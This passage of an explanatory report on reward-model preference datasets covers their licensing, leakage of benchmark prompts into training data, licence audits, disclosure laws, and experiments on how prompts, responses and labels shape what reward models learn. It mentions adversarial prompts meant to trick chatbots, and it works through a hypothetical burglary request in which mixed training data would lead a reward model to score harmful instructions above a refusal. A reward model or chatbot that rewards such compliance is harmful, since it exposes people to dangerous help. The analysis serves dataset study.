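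A shortage of multiple-choice prompts therefore can't explain the fall by itself. The shortage might do more harm under PPO than under DPO, or PPO might lower the score whatever the prompts are. The second explanation is more likely given the earlier research Wang and colleagues cite, which found a similar fall with PPO. They do not report testing their suspicion about the shortage by adding multiple-choice prompts and repeating the training, so it remains a reasonable guess.

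### What CC-BY-4.0 can promise

Deleting ChatGPT's replies mainly deals with OpenAI's terms, because it lets Nvidia say that it did not use ChatGPT's responses in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, even as context. The deletion may not be quite complete, because users sometimes paste a chatbot's words into their own messages. If the tenant had quoted a sentence from ChatGPT's letter and asked for a softer one, that sentence would still be in the tenant's message.

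Deleting the replies leaves the rights in the user turns unsettled. The new models also rewrite the tenant's letter, so the tenant's sentences can reappear in the new assistant turns and in both responses.

Nvidia's researchers describe ShareGPT as a place where people "voluntarily share" conversations, and they list its licence as CC0, the label an anonymous uploader had given it. They report that the annotators consented to the use of their work for training, but report no such consent from the people who wrote the ShareGPT prompts.

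The position is better for WildChat, whose users had agreed to the collection of their conversations. The CC-BY-4.0 label on HelpSteer3-Preference therefore covers parts with very different histories:

| Part of the dataset | Who made it | Can Nvidia license it? |
|---|---|---|
| User turns from ShareGPT | ShareGPT's users | Not without permission that nobody seems to have obtained |
| User turns from WildChat | WildChat's users | Only as far as their agreement with Ai2 allows |
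| New assistant turns and responses | models that Nvidia could use commercially | Yes, except for any of the user's own sentences |
| Scores and explanations | paid annotators | Yes, if their contracts pass on the rights |
| Selection and arrangement | Nvidia | Yes |

By applying the licence label, Nvidia promises not to object to any use that follows the licence. This is useful because Nvidia and its vendors produced most of the expensive parts of the dataset. But Creative Commons licences don't guarantee that the publisher holds every right in the work, so a company can't rely on the label if the tenant complains.

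A cautious company could use only the general and STEM subsets of HelpSteer3-Preference, which come from WildChat and contain 23,556 samples, or 58% of the total. It would lose all the code and multilingual prompts, including the subset that produced the 82.4% score on RM-Bench. It could also use the first HelpSteer, the only one of Nvidia's three collections whose prompts all came from a vendor or from templates. That dataset's licence is the easiest to trust, but the reward model trained on it scored lowest in the comparison of four datasets.

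## Skywork-Reward and other merged collections: lost licences and leaked test prompts

None of the datasets described so far covers everything a chatbot's users might ask. SHP has no programming questions, UltraFeedback has no follow-up questions, and HelpSteer3-Preference leaves out medical and legal advice. A developer can fill some of these gaps cheaply by merging existing datasets. But each source has its own legal terms, and with so many sources, some prompts may also appear in the tests developers use to judge reward models.

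*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) describes two large mixtures. Meta trained Llama 2's reward models on one, which combined about 1.5 million public comparisons, many from Stack Exchange, with 1.4 million of Meta's own. The RLHFlow project built the other, which developers call Preference 700K, from eight public datasets. AI models wrote about 90% of the responses in Preference 700K, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of the labels.

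### Skywork's 80,000 pairs

Liu and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company Skywork AI, wanted a smaller mixture that concentrated on skills such as maths and programming. They started with about 378,000 pairs from seven public datasets and kept 81,973:

| Source | Pairs kept | Contents | Labels from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | requests and responses written by Llama models | ArmoRM, a reward model |
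| OffsetBias | 8,504 | pairs whose worse response looks good but contains an error | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | mostly ShareGPT prompts with new responses | paid annotators |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | prompts that try to trick a chatbot, with refusals and answers | people |

Language models wrote the Magpie prompts. The method gives a chatbot only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. Because a language model continues whatever text it receives, the chatbot makes up a user's message and then answers it. A Llama model might well produce a request for a letter about damp this way, but no real tenant would be behind it. ArmoRM then scored five responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became the preference pair.

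Magpie made up 93% of the original 378,000 pairs, so Liu and colleagues cut it heavily. They ranked its pairs by the average of the two ArmoRM scores, but found that ArmoRM often rated the smallest Llama model's responses above those of much larger models. They attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and manually subtracted 0.1 from the smallest model's scores and 0.05 from those of Llama 3 70B. They did not tune these corrections. They then kept the top 30% of pairs in maths and in programming, and the top 10% of everything else. Only 42 of the smallest model's 98,000 pairs remained.

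Half of the Magpie pairs they kept are about maths, and only 337 (0.6%) are editing tasks like the tenant's request for a firmer letter.

Liu and colleagues filtered WildGuardMix differently. Its prompts include harmful requests, where a refusal counts as the better response, and harmless ones, where an answer does. When they added all the adversarial prompts, the reward model lost more general ability than it gained in safety. They therefore kept only the pairs that an earlier version of the model already ranked correctly, which mostly reinforce what the model already does.

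Skywork's larger reward model, with 27 billion parameters, ranked first on RewardBench in October 2024 with a score of 93.8%. The same base model scored 92.6% when trained on all 378,000 pairs and 88.1% when trained on Preference 700K. Careful selection worked well here, partly because Skywork had chosen data on maths, programming and safety, which RewardBench tests directly. The team later raised the score to 96.8% with further filtering and some extra Magpie pairs, but did not release that model, partly because it could not tell whether the model had improved or had just been fitted to the test.

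Skywork published the 80,000 pairs on Hugging Face. Liu and colleagues describe the size, responses and labels of each source but not its licence, so a company has to look up the terms. HelpSteer2 is under CC-BY-4.0, though the doubts about its ShareGPT prompts still apply. Llama 3.1 models wrote 57,467 of the Magpie pairs, so Meta's naming rule may apply. The other 2,072 Magpie pairs came from Llama 3, whose licence did not yet allow distillation. A cautious company could drop these without losing much, since they are only 2.5% of the collection.

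### How test prompts reached the training data

While Liu and colleagues were writing their paper, the maintainers of RewardBench warned them that about 5,000 prompts in the collection might overlap with the test. The prompts came from Magpie Ultra, the part written by Llama 3.1 405B, and Skywork had not copied them from the test. The maintainers suspect that Llama had been trained on the test prompts and reproduced them when it generated users' messages.

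This is plausible because RewardBench reuses prompts from older tests. One of those, LLMBar, took some of its prompts from widely used training data such as Alpaca, the set of AI-written instructions that also went into Evol-Instruct. A single Alpaca instruction could therefore have travelled by two routes:

- from Alpaca to LLMBar, and from there to RewardBench;
- from Alpaca to Llama's training data, then to Magpie Ultra and Skywork's collection.

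The link between Alpaca and Llama is a guess, and Liu and colleagues say the cause remains unclear. If the guess is right, a developer can contaminate a dataset by asking an AI model for prompts, even without downloading the test.

The maintainers supplied a script that looks for sequences of 7 to 13 words that a training prompt shares with a test prompt. Liu and colleagues ran it on their own collection and two others:

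| Dataset | Training prompts with a match | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Skywork, version 0.1 | 5,402 | 673 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork, version 0.2 | 445 | 460 |

For version 0.2, Skywork dropped every Magpie Ultra pair whose prompt matched one in RewardBench, leaving about 77,000 pairs. This removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but 460 of RewardBench's roughly 3,000 prompts still had a match in the collection. Liu and colleagues think the remaining matches are probably harmless.

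Removing the overlap raised Skywork's scores, from 93.8% to 94.3% for the larger model and from 92.5% to 93.1% for the smaller one, which has 8 billion parameters. The overlap therefore doesn't seem to have inflated them. Removing the remaining matches made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues guess that many of the removed pairs favoured a different kind of response from the one RewardBench counts as better. If so, the models had been trained on some of the test's questions with the wrong answers marked as right.

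The evidence for that is thin. When retraining, Skywork also used a validation set to decide when to stop, so the missing prompts may not have been the only change. Scores on a wider range of tests don't show a consistent benefit either. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the larger model's average across seven benchmarks rises from 70.5 to 71.2 with the cleaned data, while the smaller model's falls from 70.1 to 69.1.

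Contamination in a popular collection also spreads to later models. By 2025, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench were built, directly or indirectly, on Skywork's earlier models or trained on very similar data.

### Can a reward model memorise a prompt?

Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference had a much smaller overlap with RewardBench. After Wang and colleagues submitted their paper on it, the RewardBench maintainers told them that 42 of the dataset's roughly 10,000 prompts shared at least seven consecutive words with a test prompt. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because their prompts came from ShareGPT, and some of the datasets inside RewardBench may also have drawn on conversations that people chose to share.

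Two prompts can share seven words in a row by coincidence. For example, two tenants might both begin with "Please rewrite this letter to my landlord" and then paste in different letters. Wang and colleagues found that many of the 42 matches had the same opening formula but different content, so they regard 42 as an overestimate. The method can also miss real overlap, because a reworded or translated test prompt may not share seven words in a row with the original.

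Wang and colleagues removed the matching prompts and retrained the reward model. Its RewardBench score fell from 93.7% to 93.3%, which they consider a minimal change. They add that different models wrote the responses in the two datasets, so the reward model could not have memorised the score of any response in the test.

Even when it cannot rely on a memorised response, a reward model can benefit from having seen a test prompt in training. For example, the shared prompt might be a maths problem whose answer is 36, with a preferred training response that ends in 36. If the test has two new responses, one ending in 36 and the other in 38, the reward model can pick the correct one because it has learned that 36 goes with this problem, even if it could not check the working.

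A reward model learns less from seeing an open-ended test prompt in training. If the test had included the tenant's request, a model trained on it might have learned that a deadline is a good idea, but many different letters would still be acceptable. The argument that the responses were new is therefore fairly convincing for HelpSteer2-Preference, which left out programming and draws mostly on ordinary chats. It would be weaker for Skywork's collection, where many of the prompts are maths problems.

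The measured effect was about half a point in both cases, but in opposite directions, and chance differences between training runs could easily be that large. Wang and colleagues tried several learning rates, saved several versions of each model, and reported the version with the highest RewardBench score. Choosing the model this way would raise the reported score even if the two datasets shared no prompts, and it may have mattered as much as the 42 prompts.

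### Forty million pairs

Skywork's next collection, SynPref-40M, is about 500 times larger, with 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 sources on Hugging Face. AI models wrote the prompts, the responses or both in over 99% of the pairs. More than 95% are in English, and editing tasks again make up less than 1%.

AI-generated text should contain few details about real people. A scan for personal information flagged 0.07% of the pairs. Presidio had flagged a far larger share of ShareGPT, but the two scans used different tools.

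Skywork filtered the pairs in two stages. The first involved people and covered about a million pairs over eight rounds, starting from version 0.2 of the earlier collection. Each round went roughly like this:

1. Annotators checked some of the pairs. They could use search engines and chatbots, but had to make the final decision themselves.
2. AI models labelled more pairs, using similar pairs that people had checked as examples.
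3. The team trained a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones.
4. The team searched the remaining data for pairs similar to those the model had got wrong or was unsure about, and labelled them next.

The number of similar pairs to look for, $k$, depended on $p$, the probability that the reward model gave to the correct choice:

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

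The brackets mean rounding up. In this report's first example, the reward model gave the tenant's new letter a 69% chance of beating the list of tips. If the annotator also prefers the letter, 8 × 0.31 is 2.48, so the team looks for three similar pairs. If the annotator prefers the tips, the model was wrong and the team looks for eight.

The second stage processed the other 39 million or so pairs without human involvement. A pair was kept if its existing label matched the preference of the best reward model from the first stage; otherwise, AI models judged the pair. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, provided another check. About 26 million pairs remained, and in Skywork's own comparison they were better training data than any other public mixture.

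The team also took some of the 14 million discarded pairs, swapped the preferred and rejected responses, and added them back to the dataset. An 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. This suggests that many labels in public datasets are the wrong way round, at least by the standards of the benchmarks. The team did not examine the swapped pairs closely, and it acknowledges that its guidelines may not capture minority preferences.

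To avoid another leak, the team removed any pair whose opening prompt shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. This rule can't catch test questions shorter than 13 words. The team later searched both prompts and responses for shared sequences as short as five words, had an AI model examine the matches, and found no real overlap.

They also paid more attention to licensing than they had in 2024. They write that they used only sources whose terms permit redistribution, and that they keep a licence file, a list of sources with their licences, and a file of users' obligations. But their paper does not list the 40-odd sources or name the licence for the whole dataset. It announces the release of eight reward models, but describes the dataset only as collected and curated.

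The sources Skywork does name include Preference 700K, which contains SHP, Stanford's dataset of Reddit posts. Stanford had no right to sublicense those posts, so unless Skywork left SHP out, it is hard to see which terms permitted redistribution.

### Eight datasets, five sets of terms

Preference 700K shows what happens to licences in a merger. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, list its eight parts. Their figures add up to 796,391 pairs, somewhat more than the name suggests. The table adds the licence that each publisher chose:

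| Part | Pairs | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | MIT |
| UltraInteract (reasoning problems) | 161,927 | MIT |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness part | 115,396 | MIT |
| SHP | 93,301 | no standard licence |
| HelpSteer | 37,131 | CC-BY-4.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety comparisons from Peking University) | 26,874 | CC-BY-NC-4.0 |
| Distilabel-Capybara (conversations) | 14,811 | Apache 2.0 |
| Distilabel-Orca (instructions) | 6,926 | Apache 2.0 |

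Suppose a company wants to publish the whole mixture and train a commercial reward model on it. It would have to do all of the following:

- include the MIT licence text and copyright notice for each of the three MIT datasets;
- include the Apache licence text and mark the files it has changed;
- credit Nvidia for HelpSteer and Peking University for PKU-SafeRLHF;
- get Peking University's permission for commercial use;
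- get permission from the Reddit users whose posts are in SHP, or rely on an exception such as fair use.

The first three duties only require paperwork. Getting Peking University's permission might take an email and a fee, but getting the Reddit users' permission is practically impossible. The company would still have all of these duties if it put its own MIT label on the merged file, so it should list each part's terms separately.

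The non-commercial condition legally applies only to Peking University's 26,874 pairs, about 3% of the total. In practice, a company that downloads one shuffled file has to treat all of it as non-commercial unless it can tell which pairs are Peking University's.

If the file does record the sources, the company can drop PKU-SafeRLHF and SHP and keep 676,216 pairs, or 85%. That would solve its licensing problem but reopen two gaps the merger was meant to fill, because PKU-SafeRLHF is the part devoted to safety and SHP supplies most of the everyday advice.

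It would also still contain UltraFeedback, and almost half of UltraFeedback's prompts are the doubtful ones from ShareGPT and Evol-Instruct. Removing UltraFeedback would leave 42% of the original mixture. Removing only the doubtful prompts would keep more of the data, but it requires a record of where UltraFeedback got each prompt, and that record may have been lost after two mergers.

### Three audits of open licences

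The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning and legal researchers, published the best-known early audit of dataset licensing in 2023. They traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators and compared the original licences with the labels on popular hosting sites. They found licence omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50%. The figures are three years old, but the audit showed that a label on a hosting site is not reliable evidence of what a dataset's creator allowed.

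In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences further, from datasets to models and then applications. They collected details of about 365,000 datasets and 1.6 million models. For 9,112 popular models, they searched the code-sharing site GitHub for programs that mentioned them, and analysed the code to confirm that each program loaded the model. They then checked whether the licences at each step were compatible.

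They counted a conflict in 35.5% of the links between a model and an application, usually because a permissive licence had replaced a restrictive one. In 85% of these conflicts, the model had a licence written for AI, such as Meta's for Llama, and the application had a permissive licence such as MIT.

That figure depends heavily on the rules for what counts as a conflict. It was 1.1% under another research team's rules and 3.2% under those of a European Commission tool. Jewitt and colleagues make the fair point that the older rules overlook licences written for AI. But they also note that these licences generally let an application's own code have a different licence, provided the model's terms go with it. A developer who puts an MIT licence on a program that loads Llama has therefore not necessarily broken Meta's terms.

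Jewitt and colleagues found licence conflicts in 17.5% of links from dataset to model, the step that matters for reward models. Under the other two sets of rules, the figure was between 1.4% and 12.1%.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, examined whether publishers who choose a permissive licence include its text. It covered 1,015 datasets labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause, all permissive software licences. Somebody had trained a model on each dataset, and somebody else had used that model in an application. The group used software to search the files for the licence text and a copyright notice.

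Of these datasets, 96.5% lacked the full licence text, and only 2.3% had both the text and a notice naming a copyright holder. Open Assistant includes the Apache text but doesn't name a copyright holder. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has an MIT label but no licence file, so the first duty in the Preference 700K example is hard to meet because a company has no file to copy.

Jewitt and colleagues warn that missing licence text may leave users without a valid licence. This seems unlikely to matter much between Anthropic and someone who downloads HH-RLHF, because Anthropic chose the MIT label and would have trouble suing people for relying on it. The practical harm is that users don't know whom to credit and later compilers have no licence text to pass on.

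The group also found that only 7.1% of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face declared their training datasets. Nobody can tell from the other models' listings whether the developers followed the terms of the datasets they used.

### What the audits leave out

None of these headline figures is specific to preference datasets. The 7.1% covers every kind of model on Hugging Face, including image models and minor variants of other people's models, so the rate for reward models could be much higher or lower. Skywork, for example, described its 2024 training data in detail.

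The 96.5% figure also excludes datasets under Creative Commons and ODC-BY licences. These include many of the most important datasets in this field, such as HelpSteer2, PRISM, Community Alignment and WildChat.

The 2025 and 2026 audits compare labels and files, but don't check whether a publisher had the right to license what people wrote. Adding the full text of CC0 to the ShareGPT file would make it look better documented without giving anyone rights to the prompts. HH-RLHF fails the 2026 audit even though Anthropic recruited the people who wrote its prompts.

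### What developers now have to disclose

Two laws now require AI developers to publish information about their training data. One of them, the EU's AI Act, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. The European Commission's template for the summary covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, when developers use preference data. Providers use it to report public datasets, data licensed from others, scraped websites, users' conversations and AI-generated data.

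A provider must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type, such as text, used to train the model. Preference datasets are far too small to meet that threshold, so the provider can describe them in general terms. Skywork's 80,000 pairs contain roughly 94 million tokens (words or word fragments), while large language models train on trillions. The questions about users' conversations and AI-generated data have no such threshold, so the answers may reveal more.

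A developer might argue that data used only for a reward model never trained the chatbot itself. The template's reference to alignment weakens that argument but doesn't clearly settle it. A reward model published on its own, like Skywork's, probably falls outside the rule because it only produces scores and can't perform a wide range of tasks.

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems offered to Californians and released or substantially changed since 2022. Developers must publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including:

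- who supplied or owns them, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- roughly how many data points they contain, and what types of labels;
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information;
- how the developer cleaned or changed them, and why;
- when the data was collected and first used;
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

The law counts fine-tuning as training and sets no minimum dataset size, so preference data is harder to leave out than under the European template. The question about labels is especially relevant to preference data. But developers can describe many datasets together in a high-level summary, and they don't have to trace a merged collection back to its original sources. A company that trained on Preference 700K could disclose that it had used public datasets containing copyrighted text and personal information. The tenant couldn't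 tell from this disclosure whether the letter to Mr Okafor was in the training data.

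## Experiments on how dataset construction changes what reward models learn

Nvidia compared four finished datasets, but such a comparison can't show whether the prompts, responses or labels made the difference, because a reward model learns from all three at once. Movva and colleagues instead looked for patterns within seven datasets: the Arena comparisons, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Stanford's Reddit data, PKU-SafeRLHF and the mixture behind Ai2's Tulu 3 chatbots. They left out questions with an objectively correct answer, such as maths and coding problems, so their results concern matters of taste and judgement.

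### From records to a list of preferences

Their method has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, and the researchers subtract one response's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes data with a few features at a time, then learns 32 features from these differences. About four of them are active in any one pair.
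2. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in a phrase, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning.

The regression in step 3 is:

$$\Pr(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

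Here $z$ is how much more strongly response A has the feature than response B, and $\ell$ is the difference in their word counts. The regression fits $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the labels. Including length matters because people often choose longer responses, and many other features correlate with length.

The first two steps find the measurable preferences, which are the ways the paired responses differ, without using the labels. The third step finds the expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict people's choices. In Community Alignment, for example, 12% of the pairs differ in whether the response makes its answer depend on the user's circumstances. The dataset can be used to measure a preference about this, but the labels show almost none, since such responses win only about 1 point more often.

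The features capture about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. But they are only correlated with winning responses, and may accompany them for some unrelated reason. Even misleading correlations matter to developers, because a reward model can learn them as easily as real preferences.

### One harmful request in two datasets

Some of the features have large effects on how often a response wins:

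| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | refuses the request | −31 |
| Arena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
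| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 |

HH-RLHF's red-teaming workers picked the more harmful response, so the published labels evidently treat the other one as preferred.

Suppose the tenant gives up on letters and asks how to break into Mr Okafor's office to take back the deposit, and one response refuses while the other explains how to force the lock. If the two responses are equally long, the refusal would win about 34.5% of the time in Arena and 57% in HH-RLHF. Each percentage is 50% plus half the figure in the table, because the figure is the difference between the win rate of responses that have a feature and the win rate of responses whose rival has it.

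A reward model that fitted these rates exactly would learn a score gap of $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the refusal's chance of winning:

| Training pairs | Refusal wins | Refusal's score minus the other's |
|---|---|---|
| Arena only | 34.5% | −0.64 |
| HH-RLHF only | 57% | +0.28 |
| Half from each | 45.75% | −0.17 |

The evenly mixed data would train the model to score the burglary instructions slightly higher than the refusal. For the refusal to score higher, HH-RLHF would have to supply about 69% of such pairs. This calculation is rough because the Arena feature covers refusals of every kind, while the HH-RLHF feature covers only violent and illegal requests.

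The reward model might learn different preferences from the two datasets instead of averaging them. Suh and Chang's classifier easily distinguished Arena users' messages from those of HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, and a reward model could probably do so too. It might then favour refusals for requests that read like a crowdworker's and compliance for those that read like an Arena user's. In that case, the tenant's wording would affect the score as much as the danger of the request.

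Movva and colleagues had an AI model check 10,000 pairs from each dataset for the same features. Flippant jokes help a response win on Reddit and in Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helps on Reddit and helps strongly in Arena, but in PRISM it has the largest negative effect of any feature they compared. Different prompts may explain some of these results, so the labellers don't necessarily have different tastes. PRISM asked many of its participants to raise values or controversies, and a joke that suits a question about burnt rice may not suit one about abortion. The datasets differ in their people, prompts and responses all at once, so the comparison can't separate the effects of each.

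The sustainability result shows more clearly how prompts can affect what labels seem to mean. Community Alignment's annotators strongly rejected responses that emphasised sustainability, although 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's request. A reward model trained on these labels might still penalise discussion of sustainability when a user wants it. Adding prompts where sustainability is relevant would give the model evidence against penalising it in those cases.

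### Why PRISM and Community Alignment measure different things

Community Alignment's annotators received the same instruction as PRISM's, to talk about something that represents their values, but the two datasets can measure quite different preferences. In PRISM, responses often differ in whether the chatbot engages with the subject. For example, one gives information about abortion or religion and another declines. In Community Alignment, nearly all responses engage, but they differ in what they recommend or emphasise.

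Movva and colleagues attribute this to how the developers sampled the responses. PRISM drew on 21 chatbots that differed in style and in their rules about sensitive topics, and used settings that made their answers more random. Community Alignment asked a single model for four responses with diverse values, which varied the content but kept the style fairly constant.

The explanation is plausible, but the prompts differed too. Llama wrote most of Community Alignment's opening prompts and had to avoid sensitive subjects. Chatbots have less reason to decline such prompts, so PRISM's 21 chatbots would also have refused them less often. The comparison shows a correlation with the sampling method but does not isolate the effect of the responses. A cleaner test would be to send PRISM's prompts to Llama with the request for diverse values and repeat the analysis.

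A developer can run the first two steps before paying for any labels. If they find that the tenant's request produces four equally firm letters, they can change the sampling before asking annotators how firm a letter should be.

### Changing only the labels

Movva and colleagues also measured the effect of the labels alone. They took the Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, where one response typically refused a harmful request and the other complied, and swapped the winner and loser without changing the prompts or responses. They then trained a reward model on the changed data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench with new human-written prompts.

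With the original votes, the model got 8.9% of the safety questions right, well below the 25% expected from guessing. After 1,000 swaps it got 46.2%. The abstract's "+37%" refers to this gain, in percentage points. Accuracy on the rest of the test barely changed.

Only the labels changed, so the experiment is good evidence that they caused the difference. The result is also striking because so few labels changed, while the two Arena releases contained about 240,000 comparisons before filtering. But 46.2% is still poor, since the leading reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* score above 90% on the same questions. Anyone who copies the method should also check for the side effect seen in WildReward, where corrected refusals made the model too likely to treat harmless requests as harmful.

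Swapping labels also replaces users' stated preferences with the researchers' view of what users should want. This is easy to defend for burglary instructions but harder for sexual content, where Arena voters also preferred the less restrained response and some developers would agree with them.

Another experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2* changed the conditions in which people worked. The same annotators reviewed three sets of preference pairs with a similar mix of tasks. A reward model that averaged 71.0 across the benchmarks before this extra data improved by different amounts:

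| What the annotators had | Average after training |
|---|---|
| the conversation and responses only | 71.4 |
| also AI-written notes on the task and what a good response needs | 72.1 |
| also search engines, chatbots and a detailed procedure | 74.2 |

The three sets were not identical, and models trained on them before the review differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 could therefore be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is much too large for that. The experiment mostly isolates the effect of labelling quality, but the annotators' decisions also determined which pairs stayed in the training data.

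### Training on one dataset at a time

The largest direct comparison of public preference data is also in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The team trained a separate reward model on each of 39 datasets and mixtures, using the same method, and another on everything combined. These are some of the results:

| Training data | Human votes | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything combined | 65.5 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
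| UltraFeedback | 64.4 | 64.7 | 68.8 |
| Preference 700K | 63.6 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | 65.5 | 65.9 | 68.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | 61.5 | 56.8 | 63.6 |
| Arena-100k | 69.4 | 52.2 | 61.7 |
| HelpSteer | 56.9 | 55.8 | 61.7 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | 41.9 | 31.3 | 44.8 |

The reward model trained on Arena-100k, a release of about 100,000 Arena comparisons, was the best at predicting human votes but one of the weaker models on RewardBench 2. At first sight, this suggests that models learn what people want from real users' votes, and learn to do well on benchmarks from UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels.

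However, the votes in the test also come from Chatbot Arena, so a model trained on Arena data has learned from the same website, similar prompts and the same kind of voter. The next best predictor was trained on another Arena release. Some prompts may appear in both the training data and the test, since Arena users often repeat earlier ones. The 5-point lead over UltraFeedback shows that Arena data is good for predicting Arena votes, but not that it is better for predicting what people in general prefer.

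Refusals probably explain part of Arena-100k's low score on RewardBench 2. Safety is one of the six parts averaged in the benchmark, so the 37-point safety improvement that Movva and colleagues achieved would add about 6 points to the total, half the gap between Arena-100k and UltraFeedback. The voters' preference for headings and bold text may also have lowered the Arena-100k model's score on RM-Bench, which was 58.4, compared with 71.8 for the UltraFeedback model.

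By contrast, a model trained on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF disagreed with Arena voters more often than random guessing would. This fits the conflict over refusals, but the model also did slightly worse than guessing on two tests of correctness, so it seems to have learned few general signs of a good answer. Anthropic meant the harmlessness data to be used together with the helpfulness data, so it would be unfair to judge all of HH-RLHF by these results.

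Combining all the datasets produced an average score of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 of the best single mixture, which Ai2 had assembled for one of its OLMo chatbots. Adding datasets doesn't reliably help, perhaps because some of their labels conflict.

In this comparison, the choice of dataset changes the resulting reward model, but the cause is unclear because the prompts, responses, labels and number of pairs all differ between datasets. For instance, HelpSteer3 beats HelpSteer2 by 4.6 points on average, but it also has about four times as many samples, newer responses and a wider range of prompts.

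### More prompts or more responses per prompt

A developer with a fixed budget can collect many prompts with a few responses each, or fewer prompts with many responses each. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested this choice by training reward models on different amounts of data from a set of 11,000 mathematics questions. Some runs used every question and varied the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40. Others kept 40 solutions per question and used only some of the questions, starting with an eighth of them.

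This let the researchers compare training sets of equal size with different numbers of questions. For example, all 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each give 55,000 examples, as do 1,375 questions with 40 solutions each. To test a reward model, the researchers had a chatbot write 4 or 64 answers to each new maths problem and checked whether the answer the reward model scored highest was correct. At every size, the model trained on more questions did better, and its advantage was larger with 64 answers than with 4.

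The experiment isolates the trade-off between prompts and responses well and shows a causal effect within mathematics. Its results are consistent with Ouyang and colleagues' experience with pairs from the same prompt and with WildReward's finding that data from more users helps.

Two features of the experiment limit how widely its result applies. Its labels recorded whether a solution was correct, which is simpler than recording which of two responses someone prefers. Every comparison also included a condition with 40 solutions per question, far more than any of the main preference datasets collect. The experiment supports finding new questions before writing a fortieth solution to an old one, but it doesn't settle whether UltraFeedback should have collected two responses per prompt instead of four.

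### Selecting prompts by how much the responses vary

He and colleagues asked which prompts are worth keeping. They collected five responses to each prompt from different models, had an AI model score them from 0 to 9, and calculated the variance, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average. For the tenant's request, scores of 8, 7, 8, 6 and 7 would give a variance of about 0.6, while scores of 9, 8, 3, 2 and 7 would give about 7.8. They counted a variance of up to 1.5 as low and above 3 as high.

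Prompts with low variance worked best. They also beat, by an average of 2.2 points, prompts that two AI models had rated as top quality from their text alone. He and colleagues think that when the responses are close in quality, the chatbot has to learn finer distinctions instead of just avoiding obvious mistakes.

They then added their improvements to the dataset one at a time, keeping it at 14,000 pairs:

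| Change | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference data | 40.37 | |
| Simpler scoring of responses | 42.15 | +1.78 |
| Better choice of response pairs (three changes) | 44.61 | +2.46 |
| Low-variance prompts | 45.68 | +1.07 |

These results don't show that prompts matter least, because the researchers changed the prompts last, when there may have been less left to improve. A different order might have given different gains. The prompt filter also depends on the responses, since it selects prompts by how evenly a particular group of models answers them rather than by topic or wording.

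These experiments show causal effects, but they tested chatbots trained directly on the preference pairs with DPO, so the results may not hold for reward models. DPO makes a chatbot more likely to write responses like the preferred ones, so it benefits from prompts that already have good responses. A reward model has to score terrible responses accurately as well as good ones, and prompts whose responses vary widely in quality might help with that.

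### Rewriting poor prompts

Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, tried to repair weak prompts rather than discard them, as selection does. They took 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and had the chatbot they were training write two responses to each. If a reward model gave either response a low score, GPT-4o diagnosed what was wrong with the prompt, such as missing information or an unclear format, and rewrote it. The chatbot then answered the new prompt. This cycle could run up to three times, after which the reward model labelled the final pair.

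The researchers trained copies of Llama 3 8B with DPO on data treated in different ways and tested them on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares each chatbot's answers with another model's. These are the win rates, adjusted for length:

| Treatment of the data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original prompts | 11.90% |
| Weak examples discarded | 9.00% |
| Prompts paraphrased | 9.75% |
| Responses improved, prompts unchanged | 11.81% |
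| Weak prompts rewritten | 18.78% |

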